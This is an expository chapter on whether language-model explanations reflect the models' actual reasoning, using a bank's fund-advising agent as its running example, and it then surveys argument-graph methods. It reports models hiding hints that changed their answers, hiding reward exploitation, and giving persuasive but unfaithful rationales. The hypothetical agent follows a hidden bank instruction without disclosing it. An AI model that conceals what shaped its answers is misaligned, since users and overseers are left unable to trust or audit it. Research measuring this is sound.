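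An explanation can be plausible, meaning that people find it convincing, without being faithful to the process that produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that researchers often confuse plausibility with faithfulness.

If the agent cites the saver's three years, she can't tell from the explanation, however carefully she reads it, whether those three years or the bank's instruction produced the recommendation. An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. "I recommended it because your message contained the word *flat*" sounds absurd, but it could accurately describe how a program works.

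Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because if they already understood how the model worked, they wouldn't need the explanation. People's ratings of explanations therefore measure plausibility.

An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful to the system's actual reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that explains its answers by highlighting words in the input. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the answers with sensible-looking highlights, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Similarly, a bank can't show that its agent's explanations are faithful by showing that customers who read them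 choose better funds.

Whether an explanation is faithful matters even if the customers do well. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), which treats plausibility and persuasiveness as the same thing, points out that someone who asks for an explanation wants to understand how the decision came about, not to be convinced that it was correct. An agent that replies with a plausible but unfaithful account is persuading someone who asked for information.

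Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model's reasoning and so loses some of it. They recommend asking how faithful a method is, for which models and on which questions. The same question helps in interpreting the experiments below, since none of them shows that models always or never report their reasons.

### Why an agent's account of itself is another output

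When a user asks a language model why it gave an answer, the model generates more text, with no built-in readout of the process that produced the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) concludes that models explain themselves without access to information about how they made their predictions, so their explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection.

When a model explains a financial recommendation it has made, some trace of how it reached that recommendation may still be available, because the model can draw on numbers it computed for earlier words as it writes. But ordinary training doesn't force the explanation to depend on that trace. The model has learned from many texts in which people explain their financial choices, and it can write a sensible explanation from those alone.

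A chain of thought, the text that a model writes before its answer, is a better candidate for the model's actual reasoning than an explanation written afterward. The model takes the chain of thought into account when it writes the answer, whereas a later explanation can't have influenced it. However, the model may already have been likely to give the same answer before it wrote the first step, or something in the prompt may have influenced both the steps and the answer without being mentioned in either.

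### Planting a hint

Since reading can't settle the matter, researchers change something and watch what happens. The most common procedure is the hint test:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question again, but add a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer. Only the hint has changed, so it presumably caused the switch.
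4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The result is a rate:

$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{switches in which the chain of thought acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin's team took tasks from a set of hard reasoning problems and added a bias to the prompt, for example by attributing one answer to an authority. The biases systematically shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention the biases.

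Developers have since trained "reasoning models", which learn through reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought before they answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested two of them using six kinds of hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful chains tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Chen and colleagues also found that training models on whether their final answers were right improved faithfulness only modestly before the gains levelled off. When such training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, the model disclosed this in its chain of thought less than 2% of the time.

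### The test applied to the fund adviser

Suppose an auditor tests the bank's agent, using the bank's instruction to recommend the stable fund as the hint. He begins with a customer who is saving to retire in thirty years. Without the instruction, the agent recommends the risky fund because thirty years is long enough to recover from bad years. With the instruction, it recommends the stable fund and explains that the risky fund once lost 35% in a single year and that many investors sell in a panic after such a fall. Both statements may be true, but the agent fails the test because its explanation doesn't mention the instruction that changed its recommendation.

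The auditor then repeats this for 1,000 customers. For 400 of them, the instruction changes the agent's recommendation from the risky fund to the stable fund. The agent mentions the instruction to 100 of those 400, so its faithfulness rate is 100/400, or 25%.

The test provides no information about the other 600, including the saver who wants a flat in three years. The agent recommends the stable fund to her with or without the bank's instruction. Her three-year timeline and the instruction might each be enough to produce that recommendation, and a test that looks for changed answers can't determine which one did when both were present.

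She can't run the test herself either, because she can't delete the bank's instruction from the agent's input and probably doesn't know that it exists. But she can change her own details and ask again. If the agent recommends the stable fund whether she needs the money in three years or in thirty, she has good reason to think that her three-year timeline didn't decide the recommendation, though she still won't know what did.

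### Results from newer models

Young ran the hint test on twelve reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 questions from two exam-style collections. The five hints that consisted of added text led the models to switch answers 10,276 times. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that 69.7% of the chains of thought in these cases openly relied on the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the variation.

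These rates are much higher than those Chen and colleagues found, but they don't establish that newer models are more faithful. DeepSeek-R1, which both studies tested, scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Chen and colleagues'. Young attributes the higher score to more explicit hints, a broader standard for what counts as acknowledging a hint, and possible updates to the model.

He also scored the same chains of thought a second way, using a keyword search to count any chain that mentioned the hint and three other language models to judge the chains in which the search found nothing.

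| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, according to the single judge | Acknowledged, according to the keyword method |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag attached to the question marks this answer as correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
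| This answer comes from unauthorized access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The results for the professor hint depend heavily on how the chains of thought are scored. Almost every chain of thought mentioned the professor, but in nearly half of them the judge did not find that the reasoning relied on the professor's opinion. Presumably, in many of these, the model noted the opinion and then argued for the same answer as if it had reached it independently. An agent could likewise mention the bank's instruction and then argue for the stable fund as if the instruction had made no difference.

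The judge scored models as most open about hints that involved breaking rules and least open about appeals to an expert or to their own earlier answers. Customers often make both kinds of appeal, citing experts or reminding the agent of what it told them earlier. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that faithfulness also varies with where and how a cue about someone's preferences reaches the model, so a result for hints in the question may not hold for instructions from a bank.

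Young also compared the chain of thought with the final answer, which is the part a customer would normally read. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young infers that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. Another possible explanation is that the models were told to select exactly one answer, and a very short reply leaves out nearly everything. Under either explanation, a customer who reads only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint.

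Asking an agent to explain its answer afterwards may not reveal its actual reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) found that what models wrote in their reasoning affected their answers, but that they gave other explanations when asked. These explanations could seem harmless even when the models had acted on objectionable reasoning.

### What the hint test can and cannot establish

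*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is reasonable, because every explanation leaves something out. A hint might only draw the model's attention to an option, and the model might then weigh real considerations in favour of that option and report them accurately. That chain of thought would be incomplete, but calling it unfaithful implies that it is false. How much the omission matters still depends on what the listener wanted to know, and the saver would probably most want to know about the bank's instruction.

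Some of the switches may also be accidental. Young ran each question without a hint only once, and a model split between two answers might switch answers after any small change to the text.

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) points out that such tests only compare a model's outputs with one another, so they measure whether those outputs are consistent. A model might pass because nobody has yet found the change that would expose an inconsistency. The hint test is therefore better at detecting unfaithful explanations than at confirming faithful ones. Confirming that an explanation is faithful would require comparing it with what the model computes.

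### Evidence from inside the model

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an attempt at that comparison. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, looked for patterns of activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku that correspond to recognizable concepts, then traced how these patterns affected one another.

In one case, the model added 36 and 59 using several paths in parallel. One path estimated the sum, while another worked out its exact last digit (6 and 9 make a number ending in 5). Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it got this answer, the model described the school method of adding the 6 and the 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

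This explanation clearly describes a method that works, but the model hadn't used that method. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by simulating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic. If so, a model can give an unfaithful explanation even when it has no secret instruction to hide.

On a harder problem, the model wrote that it had calculated the cosine of a large number, but the researchers found no sign of such a calculation. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead to that answer. The same model explained itself faithfully when it needed the square root of 0.64, and the researchers found the intermediate step from its written reasoning inside the model as well.

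Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the computation even for short prompts, so the missing cosine calculation may have happened in the part it doesn't capture. At the time, people needed a few hours to understand what the method revealed about a prompt of a few dozen words, so no bank could check its agent's conversations that way.

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic took up a related question in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*: which of a model's internal contents can it put into words? A model processes text in layers, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers for each token. Call this list $h_{\ell,t}$ for layer $\ell$ and token $t$. The researchers measured how a small change in the list would affect the final layer, at that token and at later tokens $t'$, and averaged the effect over a thousand texts:

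$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Since the final layer determines which word comes next, $J_\ell$ lets researchers identify, for each word in the vocabulary, an internal pattern that generally makes the model more likely to say that word at some point. The averaging picks out content the model could express in many situations, not just what it is about to express in one.

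Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, its internal pattern for "soccer" was strongly active. When they replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby", the model said it had thought of rugby. Its report therefore depended on an internal state, which is evidence against the view that models invent everything they say about themselves.

But these patterns make up only a small part of what the model represents. The researchers split the model's full representation of a concept into a part built from these expressible patterns, which accounted for about 6–7% of its variance, and the remainder. They then repeated the swap with each part. Swapping the small part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder at equal strength. These results suggest that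 a model can hold a good deal of information about a concept in a form that it can't directly talk about. They don't mean that a model can report 6% of its reasons, since variance measures how much the numbers vary and not how much each reason matters.

Another experiment shows how a factor can affect an answer without being available to report. The researchers gave the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. The model supplied an adjective when asked for the next word, but the pattern for the word "adjective" appeared only when they asked which part of speech should come next. The model used the grammatical fact both times, but the fact became expressible only when the researchers asked about it explicitly.

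The bank's instruction might likewise tilt the recommendation without the agent having "the bank told me to" ready to say. If so, asking the agent directly whether the bank had given it instructions might make it able to report them, which gives the saver a reason to ask specific questions. Even then, the agent may leave out of its reply something it is able to say. The researchers also stress that their method is approximate, and in its basic form it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token.

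### When a chain of thought is informative

The same research suggests that a model can report deliberate, multi-step reasoning more easily than quick associations, which gives some grounds for optimism. According to Anthropic's summary, when the researchers blocked the expressible patterns, Claude still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts but lost its more complex abilities.

Some problems take more steps than a model can carry out internally, so it has to write down intermediate results, as a person does when multiplying long numbers on paper. The written chain of thought is then part of the computation, and a reader can learn something from it. Young describes an earlier test in which Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them to see whether the answers changed. The answers depended on the text much more in some tasks than in others.

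*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) measured how often an answer depended on an individual step. On school mathematics problems, the rate was 88% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 54% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In general-purpose models it was below 18%, and the paper calls their reasoning "decorative." That label may be unfair, because a step can be unnecessary when other steps support the same answer. For example, when GPT-5.4 judged whether a review was favourable, it wrote five steps, any one of which was enough to reach the answer.

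Choosing between two funds is probably more like judging a review than solving a long mathematics problem. A model can settle on a recommendation from a short description and then write several reasons, any of which would justify it. If so, the chains of thought behind everyday advice are among those that the argument from necessity supports least.

Models can also do more reasoning without writing it out than one might expect. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gave models filler tokens, meaningless text that provides room for extra computation. With filler, Claude Opus 4.6's score on a set of arithmetic problems rose from 61.7% to 91.7%, although the paper warns that the way it had to test this model may have affected the result. GPT-5.2 gained only three points and did slightly worse on multiplication. A model that can do more without writing it out has to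 show its reasoning on fewer tasks.

A chain of thought can be useful to developers who monitor their models even if it is incomplete. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that it can reveal misbehaviour as long as what the model writes tends to match what it does. How closely the two match can vary between models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

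### Training models to report on themselves

Another option is to train models to describe themselves accurately. This is most promising if they have privileged access, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines as a model's ability to draw on internal information that an observer couldn't reliably recover from the model's behaviour.

Some evidence suggests that models have some self-knowledge even without special training. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models predicted a model's behaviour with the help of its explanations. The model's own explanations improved the predictions more than explanations from a different model that had given the same answer. If the two explanations are equally plausible, the model's own must contain some information about the model itself.

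*Understanding AI from the Inside* cites Song and colleagues, who asked models to estimate their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their word choices are. The models estimated their own temperature no more accurately than that of other models. Apparent introspection may therefore sometimes be general knowledge about how language models behave.

Training seems to help. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reviews an experiment in which researchers trained models to make choices by giving random weights to the attributes of the options, so the models couldn't guess the weights from common sense. The researchers then asked in a separate conversation how heavily each attribute had counted. The answers of two trained models correlated with the true weights at 0.54 and 0.50, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 for untrained models. Correlations of about 0.5 mean that the reports captured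 roughly a quarter of the variation in the weights, so they were informative but far from reliable.

The review adds that the models may have learned a fact about their preferences in training and then recalled it, without observing how they made the decision. A recalled fact would be fine for the saver as long as it was still true. But the bank's instruction changes from month to month, so an agent that repeats what it once learned about itself would soon give outdated explanations. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found, encouragingly, that a model's self-explanations kept tracking its behaviour as that behaviour changed, even though the explanations used for training stayed the same.

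*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models learned to explain their own internal workings more accurately than other models learned to explain them. But a model's reports can be accurate without being based on the internal signal they are supposed to describe. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) showed that ordinary training on correct reports can have this result. Intervening on the model during training corrected the problem.

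All these methods work best when researchers already know the right answer, because they planted the preference or can measure the signal. A bank that wanted customers to know what instructions it gave its agent could use these methods to train the agent to disclose them. It would be much harder to train the agent to report a habit it picked up from human ratings if nobody has noticed that habit.

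### What the saver loses

An argument's quality doesn't depend on who makes it. The saver can check the point about her three years against the fund's record and her own plans, whether or not that point played any part in producing the recommendation. An unfaithful explanation therefore doesn't make good advice bad, and someone who could examine all the relevant arguments herself would have little need to know where they came from.

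The saver can't do that, so she relies on the agent to choose the arguments for her. If she knew that it would have recommended the stable fund to anyone, she could still accept the point about the three years, but she would want to hear the case for the risky fund and might ask someone else. People routinely adjust in this way when they learn that a salesman earns a commission, but an explanation that cites only the three years gives her no reason to do so.

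An unfaithful explanation also deprives the saver, and anyone who later reads the conversation, of evidence about manipulation, because it can't show how the agent chose its words. An agent with stored arguments could at least show the path it followed. A language model might give the saver an excellent argument for the stable fund in March and, after the bank changes the instruction, an equally fluent one for the risky fund in April.

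## Arguments built as explicit structures

A program can explain itself faithfully if it computes its answer from the explanation. Suppose the bank's agent lists the arguments for and against the risky fund, scores each one for strength, and feeds the list into a fixed formula that returns a recommendation. If the agent then shows the saver the list and the formula, she can see everything the last step depended on. Researchers in computational argumentation, a branch of AI that treats arguments as formal objects, have designed such systems for decades. Many recent ones get their arguments from a language model, which brings back part of the original problem.

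### The parts of such a system

Xydis, Castagna and colleagues, in *Applications of Argumentation-based dialogues*, describe a system with three parts. The knowledge base holds information, such as the past returns of the two funds. The argumentation engine builds arguments from this information, works out which arguments survive, or does both. The user interface lets a person question the engine. In what the chapter calls a one-way system, the person can inspect the reasoning but can't alter the knowledge base, while in a two-way system she can do both. If the saver mentions that her parents would cover a loss, a two-way system can build new arguments from that.

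Some engines represent each argument's premises, its conclusion and the rule that leads from one to the other. This gives an opponent three ways to attack. If the argument is that the stable fund has returned 3% a year and so will return 3% next year, the saver could undermine it by showing that the real figure was 2.5%. She could undercut it by pointing out that past returns are a poor guide to future ones, which attacks the inference rather than the premise. Or she could rebut it with a separate argument that the fund will return only 2%.

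### Dung's framework

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung showed how much one can work out about arguments without considering their internal structure. His framework is a pair $(\mathcal{A}, \mathcal{R})$, where $\mathcal{A}$ is a set of arguments and $\mathcal{R}$ records which argument attacks which. One can draw the arguments as dots and the attacks as arrows between them.

A set of arguments $S$ defends an argument $a$ if, for every argument that attacks $a$, some member of $S$ attacks that attacker. In that case $a$ is acceptable with respect to $S$. An argument that nothing attacks is acceptable with respect to any set, including the empty one. Dung offered several rules for choosing which arguments to accept overall. The most cautious gives the grounded extension, which a program finds by starting with nothing and repeatedly collecting whatever the current set defends:

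$$E_0 = \emptyset, \qquad E_{k+1} = \{a \in \mathcal{A} : E_k \text{ defends } a\}$$

It stops when a round adds nothing new. Take the saver's recommendation, the objection about inflation and the reply to it:

- $a$: You need the money in three years, so choose the stable fund.
- $b$: Inflation will eat the stable fund's return, so don't choose it.
- $c$: Inflation would cost you far less than a 35% fall, so it is no reason to avoid the stable fund.

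Argument $b$ attacks $a$, and $c$ attacks $b$. In the first round, the program accepts only $c$, because nothing attacks it. In the second round, it also accepts $a$, because $c$ attacks $a$'s only attacker. The third round changes nothing, so the grounded extension is $\{a, c\}$ and the agent recommends the stable fund. The agent can explain the recommendation by retracing these rounds.

Now suppose the saver attacks $c$ with a new argument $d$, that the risky fund made up its worst loss within a year. The program accepts $d$ first and then $b$, and no longer accepts $a$. Adding $d$ reverses the verdict, although the other three arguments are unchanged.

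The framework cannot represent one argument as only slightly better than another. If "the stable fund is safer" and "the risky fund pays more" attack each other, the grounded extension is empty, because neither can be accepted until the other is rejected. Less cautious rules would let the program accept either one, but give no basis for choosing between them. The saver's choice depends mostly on weighing such considerations, so an agent that advises her needs some measure of each argument's strength.

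### Adding support and numerical strengths

A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, or weighted argument graph, extends Dung's framework by letting arguments support each other as well as attack. It also gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1, which is its strength before other arguments affect it. The program then uses a further rule to calculate the final strengths.

One common rule is DF-QuAD, which Rago and colleagues published in 2016. It first combines the strengths $v_1, \dots, v_n$ of all the supporters of an argument into one number, and does the same for the attackers:

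$$F(v_1, \dots, v_n) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - v_i)$$

With no supporters or no attackers, the number is 0. Call the combined support $s$, the combined attack $t$ and the base score $b$. The final strength moves from $b$ towards 1 if support is greater, and towards 0 if attack is greater, in proportion to the gap:

$$\text{strength} = \begin{cases} b + (1-b)(s-t) & \text{if } s \geq t \\ b - b\,(t-s) & \text{if } t > s \end{cases}$$

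Suppose the claim is that the risky fund suits the saver, with a neutral base score of 0.5. The fund's average return of 9% a year supports the claim (0.8). Two arguments attack it: she needs the money in three years (0.6), and the fund lost 35% in its worst year (0.5). The combined attack is $1 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$, which equals the support, so the claim stays at 0.5.

If the agent leaves out the worst year, the combined attack falls to 0.6. The gap is then 0.2, and the claim rises to $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.6$. The two remaining arguments and their scores are unchanged and the calculation is correct, so the saver could check every number on her screen and find no mistake. Yet the omission has turned an even balance into a recommendation. It is the same omission as in the conversation with one-sided facts.

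| Change to the graph | Combined support | Combined attack | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| The agent omits the worst year | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A new argument of strength 0.4 attacks the worst-year argument | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| The saver lowers the average-return argument to 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

In the third row, the new argument first reduces the worst-year argument from 0.5 to 0.3, and the program then recalculates the claim. The program handles longer chains of arguments the same way, working from the outermost arguments inwards.

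DF-QuAD also lets many weak arguments outweigh a strong one. Sixty supporters with a strength of 0.05 each combine to $1 - 0.95^{60}$, or about 0.95, which outweighs a single attacker with a strength of 0.9. The formula counts the sixty separately even if they all restate the same claim, such as that bonds are safe.

A claim's score also depends on the formula. A rival rule called quadratic energy adds strengths instead of multiplying them, and would score the saver's original claim at about 0.46 instead of 0.5. Neither number is the claim's true strength. Each rule has sensible mathematical properties, and a designer has to pick one.

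### Language models as the source of arguments

Filling a knowledge base by hand is slow. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, had a language model do it instead. Their method, ArgLLM, judges whether a claim is true in three steps:

1. The model writes a short argument for the claim and another against it. The prompt allows it to decline if it has no convincing argument to offer. In the deeper version, it then does the same for each of those two arguments, which gives seven nodes including the claim.
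2. In answer to a separate prompt, the model gives each argument a score between 0% and 100% for how compelling it is.
3. An ordinary program applies DF-QuAD. It labels the claim true if the final strength is above 0.5, and false otherwise.

The claim itself also needs a base score. In one version it starts at a neutral 0.5, so that only the arguments can move it. In another, the model estimates how likely the claim is to be true, and the arguments adjust that estimate. Freedman and colleagues compared both versions with simply asking the model, and with letting it write a chain of thought first. They used three sets of 500 claims, half of them true, about common misconceptions, questions that take several steps of reasoning, and medicine. These are some of the accuracies for the version with one argument on each side:

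| Model and claims | Direct question | Chain of thought | Graph, neutral start | Graph, model scores the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, misconceptions | 78% | 79% | 74% | 81% |
| GPT-4o mini, several steps | 77% | 75% | 66% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini, medicine | 74% | 72% | 62% | 71% |
| GPT-4o, medicine | 85% | 85% | 74% | 83% |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that the method performs about as well as chain of thought and adds a faithful explanation. That is fair for the last column, but the version whose verdict depends only on the arguments does worst in every row, scoring as much as 12 points below the direct question. In the more accurate version, much of the verdict may come from the model's opinion of the claim, for which the graph contains no argument.

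One of the paper's examples is the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The supporting argument scored 0.85, the attacking argument scored 0.70, and the claim ended at 0.75. Under DF-QuAD, a gap of 0.15 would raise a neutral claim only from 0.5 to 0.575, so this claim must have started at about 0.7. The model already leaned towards "true", and the two arguments raised the claim's score by only about 0.05.

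A later test had a similar result. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, had DeepSeek-V4-Flash read transcripts of debates and discussions and predict outcomes such as which side won or whether somebody changed their mind. Over 2,186 cases, the model was right 74.4% of the time when asked directly, but only 65.7% with one layer of ArgLLM arguments and a neutral start, and 64.6% with two layers. This task is harder than the one the method was developed for, because the winner of a debate may not have the better arguments.

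Han and colleagues then built their own graph method, which generates arguments from each speaker's viewpoint and scores each argument separately from its relevance to its target. Its claims start from the estimate of a second model, a "decision model" that returns probabilities for fixed options. The graph method reached 78.4% accuracy, 1.4 percentage points more than the decision model alone (77.0%). When the claims started from a neutral value instead, accuracy fell to 74.8%. When the decision model was at least 80% confident, the graph corrected 25 of its errors and introduced 33 new ones.

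Using several models seems to help. In Ng, Jiang and colleagues' *MArgE* (2025), three small models each write up to three arguments about a claim, and a fourth, GPT-4o mini, scores them, so no model scores its own arguments. The scorer chooses from seven labels between "certain" and "uncertain", which the program converts to numbers, and it can give an invented fact a score near zero. The program can also merge nearly identical arguments, which is a partial remedy for floods of arguments. Ng and colleagues report that MArgE was significantly more accurate than single models, GPT-4o mini and earlier ArgLLMs.

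### Where faithfulness is lost again

Freedman and colleagues call the graph a faithful explanation because the program derives the verdict from the graph alone. This is true of the third step, but the first two steps are ordinary language-model output, so all the doubts about whether models report their reasons apply to them. The saver can see from the graph that an argument scored 0.8, but not why it got that score.

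Suppose the prompt of the model that builds the graph includes the bank's instruction to recommend the stable fund. The instruction might lead the model to score the three-year argument at 0.9 instead of 0.6, or to list four drawbacks of the risky fund and only one of the stable fund. The final calculation would still be correct, but the instruction would not appear anywhere in the graph.

The graph would still help an auditor, who could build it many times with the instruction and many times without it, then see which arguments disappeared and which scores changed. Recommendations in fluent prose are much harder to compare. The saver can't make this comparison because she has only one graph.

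A system also loses faithfulness if a language model makes the final decision after receiving the graph. Han and colleagues built such a system for checking facts against documents. Each passage is an argument, and when two passages contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the other. The program computes Dung's grounded extension and marks the passages in it as accepted. A language model then receives all the passages, their credibility scores and the marks, and answers the question.

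One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole through a man's oesophagus. The headline of a report described a burn, but the body said the hole was a tear caused by vomiting. The body scored 0.62 for credibility and the headline 0.40, so the program rejected the headline, and the model correctly answered no. Without the scores and marks, it had answered yes. It is unclear whether the marks changed the answer, because the model was free to ignore them and the graph doesn't show how much weight it gave them. When the researchers supplied the marks without the credibility scores, accuracy on that set of questions was 76.7%, lower than the 78.2% with neither. Supplying both raised it to 80.3%.

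Designers may not have to accept this loss for the sake of accuracy, because the formula can be more accurate than a language model. In a test on the debate transcripts, Han and colleagues gave a language model the same graph, scores and starting estimate that their formula used. The model was right 75.1% of the time, compared with 78.4% for the formula.

### Contesting a verdict

A saver who disagrees with a chatbot can say so, but she can't predict how her objection will affect its answer. The chatbot may accept a bad objection or repeat its answer after a good one. A system is contestable if people can dispute its reasoning and correct it reliably.

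Freedman and colleagues define two properties and prove that DF-QuAD has both. They call an argument "pro" if it helps the claim, directly or by attacking something that hurts the claim, and "con" if it hurts the claim. The first property is that raising the base score of a pro argument never lowers the claim's final strength, and raising that of a con argument never increases it. The second is that the same holds for adding a new pro or con argument. In one of their examples, the system wrongly rejected a claim because of a fallacious attacking argument with a score of 0.9. When a user reduced that score to 0.5, the verdict changed to true. *ArgLLM-App* (2026) presents a web application of the method that lets users make such changes and see the revised verdict.

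The guarantee covers only the direction of a change, not its size, which can be zero. It also holds when the user is wrong, so a saver misled by the 9% return can raise its score until the graph's result matches her view.

Corrections of this kind also affect only one case. If the agent overrates average returns for everyone, each customer has to notice the error separately. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) therefore introduces ArgEval, a system that builds reusable graphs. ArgEval reads policy documents, lists the available options and builds one general graph for each option. Every argument has a condition, such as a limit on the patient's age. For a new case, a language model extracts the relevant facts, the program deletes the arguments whose conditions don't hold, and DF-QuAD scores the rest. A correction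 to a general graph carries over to every later case it applies to.

Dejl and colleagues tested ArgEval on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, using four clinical guidelines. They labelled which of nine treatments suited each of 360 invented patients, using rules written with an oncologist. The best version of ArgEval matched these labels 88.2% of the time, about the same as a language model that reread the guidelines for each patient (86.3% or 87.8%, depending on the model). But ArgEval's results depended heavily on the settings, ranging from 44% to 85% with one of the two language models. Versions that gave each treatment its own starting score did particularly badly, probably because a treatment that is good in general can be wrong for a particular patient. In ArgLLM, by contrast, scoring the claim usually helped.

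The researchers then examined one patient for whom a version that matched 80.1% of the labels had ranked two unsuitable treatments too highly. They adjusted some scores in one graph and clarified the descriptions of two medical facts that the system had failed to extract. These changes raised the match across all 360 patients to 87.8%. However, this is a single demonstration, hand-picked by people who knew the right answer. A mistaken or self-interested change would spread just as widely. For example, a bank that controlled the general graph could shift its advice to every customer by changing one number.

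### Scores from measurement: detecting bias

The base scores can come from counts instead of from a model. Ayoobi, Potyka and colleagues (2025) take most of their scores this way in *Argumentative Debates for Transparent Bias Detection*, which uses argument graphs to examine whether a program that makes decisions about people disadvantages some group.

Suppose a program approves or rejects loans, and a rejected woman suspects bias. The method gathers the applicants most similar to her, called her neighbourhood, and compares the approval rates of men and women within it. Say 70% of the men and 40% of the women were approved. The argument that women are at a disadvantage starts with a strength of 0. The men's approval rate supports it with a strength of 0.7, and the women's attacks it with a strength of 0.4. Under DF-QuAD its final strength is therefore 0.3, which anyone can check is the difference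 between the two rates.

A neighbourhood can be misleading, so the graph includes standard objections that it is too small, that somebody picked its members selectively, or that it contains hardly anyone from one of the groups. If the neighbourhood is so small that the first objection has a strength of 0.75, the combined attack becomes $1 - 0.6 \times 0.25 = 0.85$. This exceeds the support of 0.7, so the argument's strength drops to 0. The method then combines neighbourhoods of different sizes into a single graph, where the claim of bias also starts at 0, like a presumption of innocence.

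Ayoobi and colleagues first tested the method on programs that they had deliberately biased, so they knew the right answers. With three neighbourhoods per person, it made no errors. An earlier argument-based method looked for bias against one characteristic at a time, so it failed completely on a program that rejected only black women. The researchers also had ChatGPT-4o make predictions from COMPAS, a widely used dataset about criminal defendants. Among 1,000 sampled people, the new method flagged 129 cases of bias against African Americans and the older one flagged none. Nobody knows how many cases were truly biased, so the higher count shows greater sensitivity but not necessarily greater accuracy.

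The paper suggests using the graph as a script for a debate. One side cites the gap in success rates, the other replies that the neighbourhood is too small, and the program uses the graph to work out who is right. In most research on debate between AI systems, a separate judge reads the exchange and decides, so the debate may not explain the decision.

Measured scores still require some judgement, because somebody has to decide what makes two applicants similar and how small is too small. Such scores are also unavailable for much of what the saver wants to know. The bank can measure how often the risky fund has fallen over three-year periods, but not how much she should mind a delay in buying her flat.

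### Who fills the graph, and who can read it

An argument graph can be unbalanced if it leaves out important arguments. In ArgLLM, the model must give one argument for and one against every point, which balances the number of arguments but not their importance. The model could meet this requirement by offering "the fund charges a small exit fee" as its argument against the risky fund. ArgEval ties its arguments to published guidelines, so an expert can at least look for gaps, though someone has to choose the guidelines.

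The base scores are harder to verify than the arguments. Freedman and colleagues say that scoring an argument is quite subjective and that people would probably disagree widely, so they judge the scores by whether the resulting verdicts are correct. That works for claims with known answers but gives no assurance about advice, where two reasonable people could score the 35% loss at 0.3 and 0.9 and get opposite recommendations from the same arguments.

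It is also unclear whether ordinary users can understand these graphs. Freedman and colleagues, Dejl and colleagues, and Ayoobi and colleagues all leave user studies to future work. The smallest graphs, with a claim and two arguments, look manageable, but three models that each write three arguments, and three more about each of those, can produce 36 arguments before any merging, each with a score. Freedman and colleagues propose using software to pick out the arguments that affected the verdict most, so that people need to check only those. This would help the saver find an inflated score, but not the missing 35% loss, because the software ranks only arguments that are already in the graph.

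## Arguing with a person turn by turn

In a conversation, the saver can ask about what an argument graph leaves out, such as the risky fund's worst year, if the rules let her speak and require the program to respond.

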